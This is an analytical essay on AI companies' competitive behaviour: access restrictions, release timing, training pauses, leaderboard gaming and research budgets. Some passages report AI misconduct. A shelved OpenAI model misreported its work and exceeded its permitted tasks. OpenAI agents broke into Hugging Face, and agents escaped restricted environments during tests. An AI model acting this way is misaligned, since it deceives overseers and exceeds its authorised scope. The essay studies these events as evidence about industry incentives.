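How a company restricts a model suggests why it does so. A company short of chips should limit how much customers use the model or charge more, while one that fears misuse should restrict who can use it or what they can request. Limiting Mythos Preview to selected customers fits either reason, but Anthropic's later arrangement fits safety better. Observer reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are variants of the same underlying model, but that Mythos is available only to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical research. If the two variants need about the same computing power, barring a customer from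 Mythos but not Fable saves few chips.

OpenAI criticised Anthropic for this kind of caution in April, when its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was built on "fear, restriction" and promised that OpenAI would expand access. In September, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a select group of organisations first, according to Techzine's *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI’s answer to Fable, begins rolling out*. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

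OpenAI then opened the model to paying ChatGPT users, and it has since managed the danger mainly by restricting requests. With GPT-6.2 it added filters for certain cybersecurity requests, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). It is also expanding its Daybreak programme, which gives verified security specialists access to tools with fewer restrictions. The filters let OpenAI keep almost all of its other business, such as drafting documents and writing ordinary software. They also protect it from the lawsuits and lost customers that could follow a major attack using Astra, so OpenAI has both safety and commercial reasons to use them.

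OpenAI responded to its risk ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol by adding monitoring and tightening filters, but it still sold both models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

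### A cheap model close behind the flagship

OpenAI began selling GPT-6.1 Sol within eleven weeks of launching GPT-6 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the company promises "near-Astra intelligence" for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's prices of $10 and $50. It later launched GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, at about one-fifth of the cost.

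In July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* described the GPT-5.6 models Luna, Terra and Sol as roughly "good", "better" and "best". Companies have long sold several versions of a product to charge demanding customers more, but this works only if those customers find the cheaper versions noticeably worse. A company that relied on charging much more for its frontier model would want to keep its cheaper models much less capable.

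OpenAI instead advertises how small the gap is. A customer who switches from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol and uses the same number of tokens pays 80% less, so OpenAI needs five times as much usage to earn the same revenue. It presumably expects that many of these customers would otherwise switch to a rival's cheap model. A company competing on products would be expected to do this, and it is probably the clearest evidence of product competition in any of OpenAI's release decisions.

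The same releases can also support the capability view. Sol was OpenAI's best version in July, but by September it was second to Astra. If a company can sell nearly the same capability at a fifth of the price a few weeks later, it needs a new flagship to keep charging the higher price. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. It evidently thinks that some buyers care about rank and others about cost, or that many care about both.

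OpenAI and Anthropic have charged the same prices for their flagship models. GPT-6 Astra's prices matched those of Claude Fable 5.1, and eight days after Anthropic's November price cut, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2. If customers saw the two flagships as interchangeable, either company could have won many customers by charging slightly less, but each may have expected the other to match any further cut. Large customers may also pay less than the list price.

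A simpler reason to sell GPT-6.2 Sol is computing costs. If Sol needs fewer chips per request than Astra, as its price suggests, OpenAI can serve more customers with the same data centres. Safety explains little of the decision, since Sol has the same cybersecurity rating as Astra, the larger model.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the larger counterpart of GPT-6.1 Sol, in October, but never released it. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests revealed two problems. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

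According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in other respects. It was better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. But it could carry on without asking the user and use outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to let an agent work around obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A test that counts only completed tasks could therefore have ranked GPT-6.1 Astra above a model that customers would rather use.

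A company competing only for the highest score would have released the version planned for October. OpenAI also had no comfortable lead. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Shelving the next version was therefore a real concession, but a limited one, because OpenAI kept the underlying model for further work and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the October release, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer.

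A company that cared only about money might have made the same choice. OpenAI earned about $770 million a week in the third quarter. If the new model would have raised this by 5%, or $38 million a week, a six-week delay would cost about $230 million. If a serious incident would cost $10 billion in lost contracts and funding, the delay would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by 2.3 percentage points. The delay would cost much more if customers who left during those six weeks never came back.

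Business customers also have reason to reject an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, because it is unreliable. Reliability is part of product competition, so OpenAI's safety explanation is hard to separate from a concern for customers. Both rest on the same two faults.

A shortage of computing power was at most a secondary reason. A pause in late September stopped OpenAI from training and using its most advanced models for 11 days, which may have made it harder to fix GPT-6.1 Astra in time for October. But the faults Jain described would have been just as serious if OpenAI had had spare chips.

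### What the training pauses can show

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the third quarter of 2026, both times after its own systems got past their restrictions. The first pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The second pause began after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error.

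| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| About 20 September | Began an 11-day pause in frontier training and internal use |
| 28 September | Said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training with internet access barred |
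| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

Together, the pauses affected at least some of OpenAI's most advanced models for about 25 of the quarter's 92 days. Yet the company's revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Mint reported that enterprise revenue doubled. A skeptic might conclude that customers don't much care whether a company keeps improving its models.

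A pause affects later models first. In July and August, customers were buying models that OpenAI had already trained, and GPT-6 Astra was far enough along for OpenAI's staff to use it weeks before its September release. If stopping work for 25 days delays each later model by 25 days, the effect on sales should appear in the following quarters, and it may be hard to distinguish from that of any other short delay.

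The pauses were also narrow. In a post about the first one, OpenAI said it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Smaller training runs continued, and employees who build and sell products could keep working. Stopping some training could even help sales for a while if it freed chips to serve customers.

Most of OpenAI's revenue growth that quarter probably came from older models and lower prices. The company had cut prices to win business from Anthropic. Astra's launch probably helped too, but the model was on sale for less than a third of the quarter, and at first only to selected organisations. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that the company still made an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, slightly more than in the previous one.

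OpenAI took the August measures partly because of preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Having a very strong model nearly ready to sell was therefore part of the reason it slowed down, and that model could then raise revenue in September. Simply comparing sales before and after the pause would therefore attribute some of the model's effect to the pause.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after training resumed and reported that it led several benchmarks. The pauses apparently did not leave the company far behind, at least by its own figures. But without them it might have released a similar model earlier or a better one on the same day. Comparing OpenAI's next two or three generations of models with those of a company that kept training throughout would be more informative.

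The pauses are more useful as evidence of what OpenAI was willing to give up. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing it used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial compared with the quarter's loss. The lasting costs may be larger, because OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Rivals that didn't do the same could use that computing for training or to serve customers.

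OpenAI had strong reasons to pause apart from any concern for the public. A training run whose agents break into other organisations exposes the company to lawsuits and new regulation. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the second pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. Once OpenAI knew its barriers were weak, training without repairs would have risked another break-in and a longer interruption.

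### Slowing down together but not alone

Anthropic's safety commitments have weakened as its models have improved. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back any model it found too risky until sufficient safeguards were in place, and to define each new level of risk before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had set general thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had already changed how the levels worked.

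The revision of February 2026 bears more directly on the race. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The policy made a safety decision depend on relative capability, which Anthropic would have little reason to do if being overtaken did not harm it. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see its rivals' capability also takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

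In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, writing in an essay quoted by Observer that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, echoed the call, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Anthropic nevertheless released a new Opus model ten days after the essay (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

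The release is weak evidence that Amodei did not mean what he wrote in his essay. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on the model before he published it, and withholding the model would not have undone the training. Anthropic's plans for future models are better evidence. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

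This combination makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier worked example, where each company would welcome a joint halt to research spending but would lose its customers if it stopped alone. If few customers switched to the better model, a company could stop without the others' agreement.

There is also a safety argument for refusing to slow down alone. If other companies would build the same dangerous systems a few months later, one company's restraint might protect nobody, and the company would lose influence over how the technology develops. A company could accept this argument even if it expected to lose no customers by slowing down. A company that is ahead can also benefit from calling for a joint slowdown, since a halt would preserve its lead.

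Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to rivals, but also that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. Neither statement is a reliable forecast, because the first is a legal warning about what might go wrong and the second helps to sell shares. Anthropic disclosed elsewhere that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Wang and Soni. Even doubling that share would take only another 6% of research computing away from other work, so delaying models would probably hurt its competitive position more.

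OpenAI stopped important training twice without waiting for Anthropic or Google to do the same and without a clear lead over them. This is a counterexample to the claim, which Wang and Soni attribute to some analysts and experts, that no leading AI company would slow down if rivals could benefit. But the pauses came after OpenAI's own agents had broken into outside systems, they ended after days or weeks, and the company kept selling products throughout. They don't show that it would slow down for a year while its rivals carried on.

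## What leaderboard chasing shows

A leaderboard ranks AI models by test scores or by people's votes. First place helps a company win customers if their spending follows relative capability, but it also brings publicity, which helps a company that competes on price and sales. Cases in which a model's score rose but its capability did not are the most useful for distinguishing these two kinds of competition, because they show what companies will do for rank alone.

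### How votes become a rating

The best-known ranking by votes is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question and receives answers from two unnamed models that the platform picks. The visitor then chooses the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The models' names appear only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway it. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, lists Google among its supporters, so at least one AI company helped fund a ranking of its own models.

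Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that sports statisticians also use. It gives each model a strength *u*. The probability that voters prefer model *i* to model *j* is *u*ᵢ/(*u*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ), as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out. On Arena's scale, a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points to the rating *R*, so the same probability is

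1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

A model rated 1,300 should win 64% of its votes against one rated 1,200, leaving ties aside. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4%. No individual user would notice that difference, but the company can still announce that it is in first place.

### Picking the best of many versions

Every rating is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose a company secretly submits ten copies of one model whose true rating is 1,200, and luck typically moves a measured rating by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 1,215 on average, and with 27 copies it will be about 1,220. If the company publishes only the highest rating, the model will place higher on the leaderboard even though it is no better.

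In practice the versions differ. If their true ratings also vary by about 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten will appear about 22 points above average. Roughly half of that gain is luck and disappears when new people vote. The other half lasts because voters do prefer that version, though perhaps for its friendly tone rather than its ability to solve harder problems.

If every company tests ten versions, all the ratings rise and the order stays roughly the same. Hirsch described the same problem in a crowd, where no one sees better if everyone stands on tiptoe.

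*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how far companies had gone in chasing leaderboard rankings. It combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used a sample of matches to identify unreleased models that companies were testing under other names. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

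An earlier episode suggests that the practice was not new. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Developing a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

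Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score can still benefit from that noise. Arena also denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as the platform had room for.

The main dispute is over how much a company gains by testing multiple versions of a model. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as more people voted.

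| Gap in rating | Votes won by the higher-rated model | Where the gap comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 51.6% | Arena's estimate of the gain from 50 private tests |
| 17 points | 52.4% | Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B |
| 38 points | 55.4% | Two versions of the larger Aya model |
| 100 points | 64.0% | The larger simulated gain |

Arena's figure is reasonable if luck is the only factor. With 3,000 votes, a rating is typically off by about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would be rated about 14 points too high. A company that designs its versions to please voters could gain more than that. In a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies suit millions of people's preferences.

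Companies can also train on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little at other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows that a model can become much better at one test without becoming much more capable in general.

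### Llama 4 and the rules since

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an "experimental" version ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The publicly available version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

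Meta denied reports that it had artificially raised Llama 4's scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). The consumers who started using Meta's AI assistant in early 2026 apparently cared little about Llama 4's rank or how Meta had obtained it.

Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. A model also loses its place if the company doesn't release it within two weeks of the score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that scores from anonymous testing count as preliminary until enough new people have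 voted, which should remove most of the luck in the scores.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Without those rules, companies can still test several versions, see the results privately, withdraw any they don't like and choose the one that voters like best.

Style probably matters less in Arena's newer rankings of coding and agents. For example, one part of the agent ranking measures how reliably an agent gives a computer text commands, and emojis can't raise that score. In October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, an AI judge replaced simple scoring rules that had sometimes mistaken empty searches for failures.

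### One model with two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score but also reports a score of 62.7% for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves.

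ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs every company's model in the same standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. The second harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and summarise long games. It raised Astra's best score by 37 points and lowered the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000.

OpenAI had argued for this change before Astra's launch. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the standard harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. With two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Customers can turn on the same settings, so 99.9% is a fair guide to what Astra can do for them, but 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

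According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Much of an apparent lead in capability can therefore come from the software around a model, and companies competing on products would be expected to improve that software.

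OpenAI also picked the best of several results. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and with OpenAI's features the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, but the published post gave 99.9%. OpenAI states that it reports the highest score at any effort level. Still, this small gain comes from choosing among test runs, as a company might choose among private versions on Arena.

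Other figures in the launch post changed after publication. Forlini found that Claude Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose to 83%, while Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. Two Anthropic scores on a health test also improved. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on AI tests at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. The changes look partly like marketing, but they could also be ordinary corrections made in a hurry.

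Rankings can disagree even when the scores are accurate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's Astra first on an index that combines many tests, but not in software engineering. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, which initially placed Astra behind Fable 5.1, rated it level with OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI could truthfully advertise first place, while a customer looking for a coding model could reasonably choose Anthropic.

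### Coding tests with faulty answers

SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of coding ability, contains 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model has to change a program so that it passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem, for example, required a function name that was not in the instructions.

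That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. If models could not solve any of these without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

Some models had seen problems from the benchmark in training, because the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of certain problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best reported score had risen over the previous six months.

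OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have earned at least 10 points on broken tasks, which is possible because some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

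These scores can mislead even if no company meant to cheat, because a company that trains on large amounts of public code is likely to include some of the test answers. OpenAI's audits also suggest that it wants more from tests than publicity, since it uses them to make safety decisions and choose research priorities. A company that overestimates its progress can waste far more money than it gains from good publicity.

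### Seven weeks in first place

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

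Some of these changes are too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Yet a table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead, at 161.29 to 161.00. The likely range is about 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158 to 169 for Fable 5, so these scores don't show which model was better.

A company can also keep the lead when one of its own newer models overtakes its old one. GPT-5.5 Pro appears to have taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released exactly seven weeks earlier. Rivals care about how long OpenAI stays ahead, which may be much longer than any single model stays in first place.

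As the earlier worked example showed, short leads are consistent with both sides of the dispute. Even a short lead can be worth money. If first place raised OpenAI's sales by 5%, holding it for seven weeks would add about $270 million at the company's third-quarter sales rate. This assumes that customers respond quickly to rank.

### What first place is worth

There seems to be no convincing study of how a change in rank affects usage, revenue or share prices. Forlini writes that topping leaderboards can help a company win customers and sometimes hire researchers, but gives no figures. Fradkin's early data from OpenRouter are evidence against a close link between rank and sales, since a Claude model continued to be used more than a Gemini model that was cheaper and had a higher coding score.

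Publicity may matter more than rank. Claude's usage rose by over 40% amid increased attention, according to an April 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By then, more than a year had passed since an Anthropic model led Epoch's index. First place might attract attention, but companies can evidently get it in other ways.

The effect of rank is hard to isolate because a new model usually changes a company's rank, capability and press coverage at the same time. A better test would use a change in rank unrelated to the models, such as the one Artificial Analysis caused by rebuilding its index the day after Astra's launch. If customers follow rankings, spending should have moved towards the models that rose, even though they had not improved. Share prices are less helpful because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares for nearly all of this period, and Google's and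 Meta's share prices depend heavily on advertising.

Investors may rely on rankings more than large customers do, because a bank can test models on its own code, while an investor may have no work to test them on. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores, but he gave no evidence that a higher score had brought any company more money. Experienced researchers probably know the tests' weaknesses, but they too may want to work for a company known for leading.

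Companies have reason to pursue leaderboard rank even if it earns them very little, because pursuing it is cheap. If a company tests ten versions on Arena, and each version answers 3,000 questions using 2,000 tokens per answer, the answers cost $1,500 at $25 per million tokens. ARC Prize's twelve main runs of Astra cost about $360,000 in total, which is less than five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Staff time adds to these costs, but choosing a flattering test result still costs far less than developing a better model.

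Private testing and selective scores therefore show only that companies think rank is worth a small expense. They only weakly support premise 1, the claim that a frontier developer's payoff depends on its relative capability. A company with no interest in racing would also pay $1,500 for a good advertisement. A company that mainly wants to be first to automate AI research gains nothing directly from an inflated score, because its researchers still have the same model. It would benefit only if the score helped it raise money or hire people.

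Heavy spending on abilities that no public leaderboard measures would be stronger evidence for premise 1. A company that spent this way to keep up with a rival could not advertise the result as a higher rank, so it would have to expect to benefit from customers noticing the difference or from faster research.

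## What research spending and investors' money show

A company can claim to put capability first without spending anything, but money it spends on research can't go to salespeople or lower prices. Budgets are therefore better evidence of priorities than interviews or most of a prospectus, which is written to sell shares and to protect the company from investors who might later sue. Saini and Wang report that Anthropic's prospectus includes a prediction that AI will transform the economy more than electricity or the internet did. But in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, Muppidi and Hirsch count 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages as being about risks.

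Budgets are still ambiguous because an AI company's largest cost is compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them), and the same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A large order for chips could mean a company expects more customers, more research or both, so it helps to know how the company divides its compute between them.

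### OpenAI's research budget

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so nearly three-quarters of the total went to research and training. The estimate relies on investor documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. It also leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

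Only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, where final training runs made up about 23% of the spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

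A follower that can cheaply copy the leader's ideas should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but its share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai doesn't fit. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but these figures give little support to the idea that followers can catch up at almost no cost.

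OpenAI's audited accounts extend the record to 2025. Zitron obtained the accounts and says the Financial Times verified them. The table uses the figures from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 times |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 times |
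| Cost of revenue, mainly inference | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 times |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 times |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 times |

OpenAI spent more on research than it earned in revenue in both years, which a company content to sell its existing models would be unlikely to do. But its spending on sales and marketing grew twice as fast as its research spending, as one would expect of a company turning to product competition. Research spending includes salaries as well as compute. Of the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft, then its main compute supplier, in 2025, $10.6 billion was for research and $6 billion was for serving customers, which gives a rough idea of how it divided its compute spending.

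Investors paid for nearly all of this research, which OpenAI could not have funded from sales. Even without research costs, the company would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI had $6 billion in revenue between August and December, when GPT-5 was its flagship model, and spent $4 billion on inference. Even with no other costs, the remaining $2 billion would have covered only a quarter of its research spending for those five months, at the year's average rate.

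The cost of a single model can be a misleading guide to research spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, probably because a larger run would have taken too long in a competitive market. Over the same period, OpenAI's total spending on research compute was growing from about $5 billion a year to a projected $9 billion.

The figures from 2026 on are larger but less detailed. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, Epoch AI reported in September. For 2026 to 2030 it projects $856 billion of spending on compute and related infrastructure against $840 billion of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. These totals combine research with inference. If OpenAI used half of the $856 billion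 to serve customers, research would take about half of its revenue, but if it used 90%, research would take about a tenth. The totals therefore don't show whether OpenAI expects to keep racing on capability, which would fit the larger research share, or to sell mature products.

### Anthropic's customers and its own research

Anthropic's accounts allow a closer look, although Tom's Hardware had to estimate part of the split.

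| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

In the first half of 2026, at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and its own use of Claude. A year earlier, the share was about half. Some of the internal use isn't research, since employees also use Claude for office work. Spending on all three fell from slightly more than 100% of revenue to 36% over the same period, so a company can devote a larger share of its compute to research while spending a smaller share of its revenue on it.

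Anthropic used compute for research while turning customers away. It told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. Even if additional customers had brought in only a third as much, each dollar of compute moved from research to serving would have earned more than $2. Anthropic evidently expected its research to be worth more than those sales.

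Anthropic made a similar choice in the third quarter, when it went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice. Such compute usually costs more per unit, and Anthropic says it rents it when demand exceeds its existing capacity. The company could have avoided some of that expense by using research chips to meet demand.

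Paying customers don't account for all of the rented compute either. Observer reports that compute and infrastructure took 58% of third-quarter revenue, which comes to about $9.8 billion. The gross margin was 85%, so serving paying customers cost at most $2.5 billion. The other $7.3 billion or so went to research, internal use and free access, compared with about $6.6 billion in the whole first half of the year.

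These choices show that Anthropic values capability highly, but not that it cares about ranking above its rivals. A company without rivals might also turn away some customers today if a better model would bring in many more next year. Research, internal use and free access together cost about 40% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 43% in the third quarter, so this spending has recently grown roughly in line with sales. The product view predicts this, though Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and so must have been acting on a forecast. A better test of competition on relative capability would be whether Anthropic increases its research budget when OpenAI does, even if its own expected sales haven't changed. The two companies' annual totals can't show this because both have been growing too quickly.

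### Operating losses and paper losses

Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $1.3 billion. Its reported net loss was $104 billion, mostly because of a $94.3 billion charge on convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments, so the net loss is a poor measure of how much it spent on competing.

When a company's valuation rises, the shares its lenders can claim become more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss to the company. If a $1 billion note converts into shares that are now worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss without paying anyone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's charge grew from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. The charge therefore measures how much more highly investors value Anthropic,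 not how much it spends on research. OpenAI's 2025 accounts include a similar $41.6 billion charge, on top of its operating loss.

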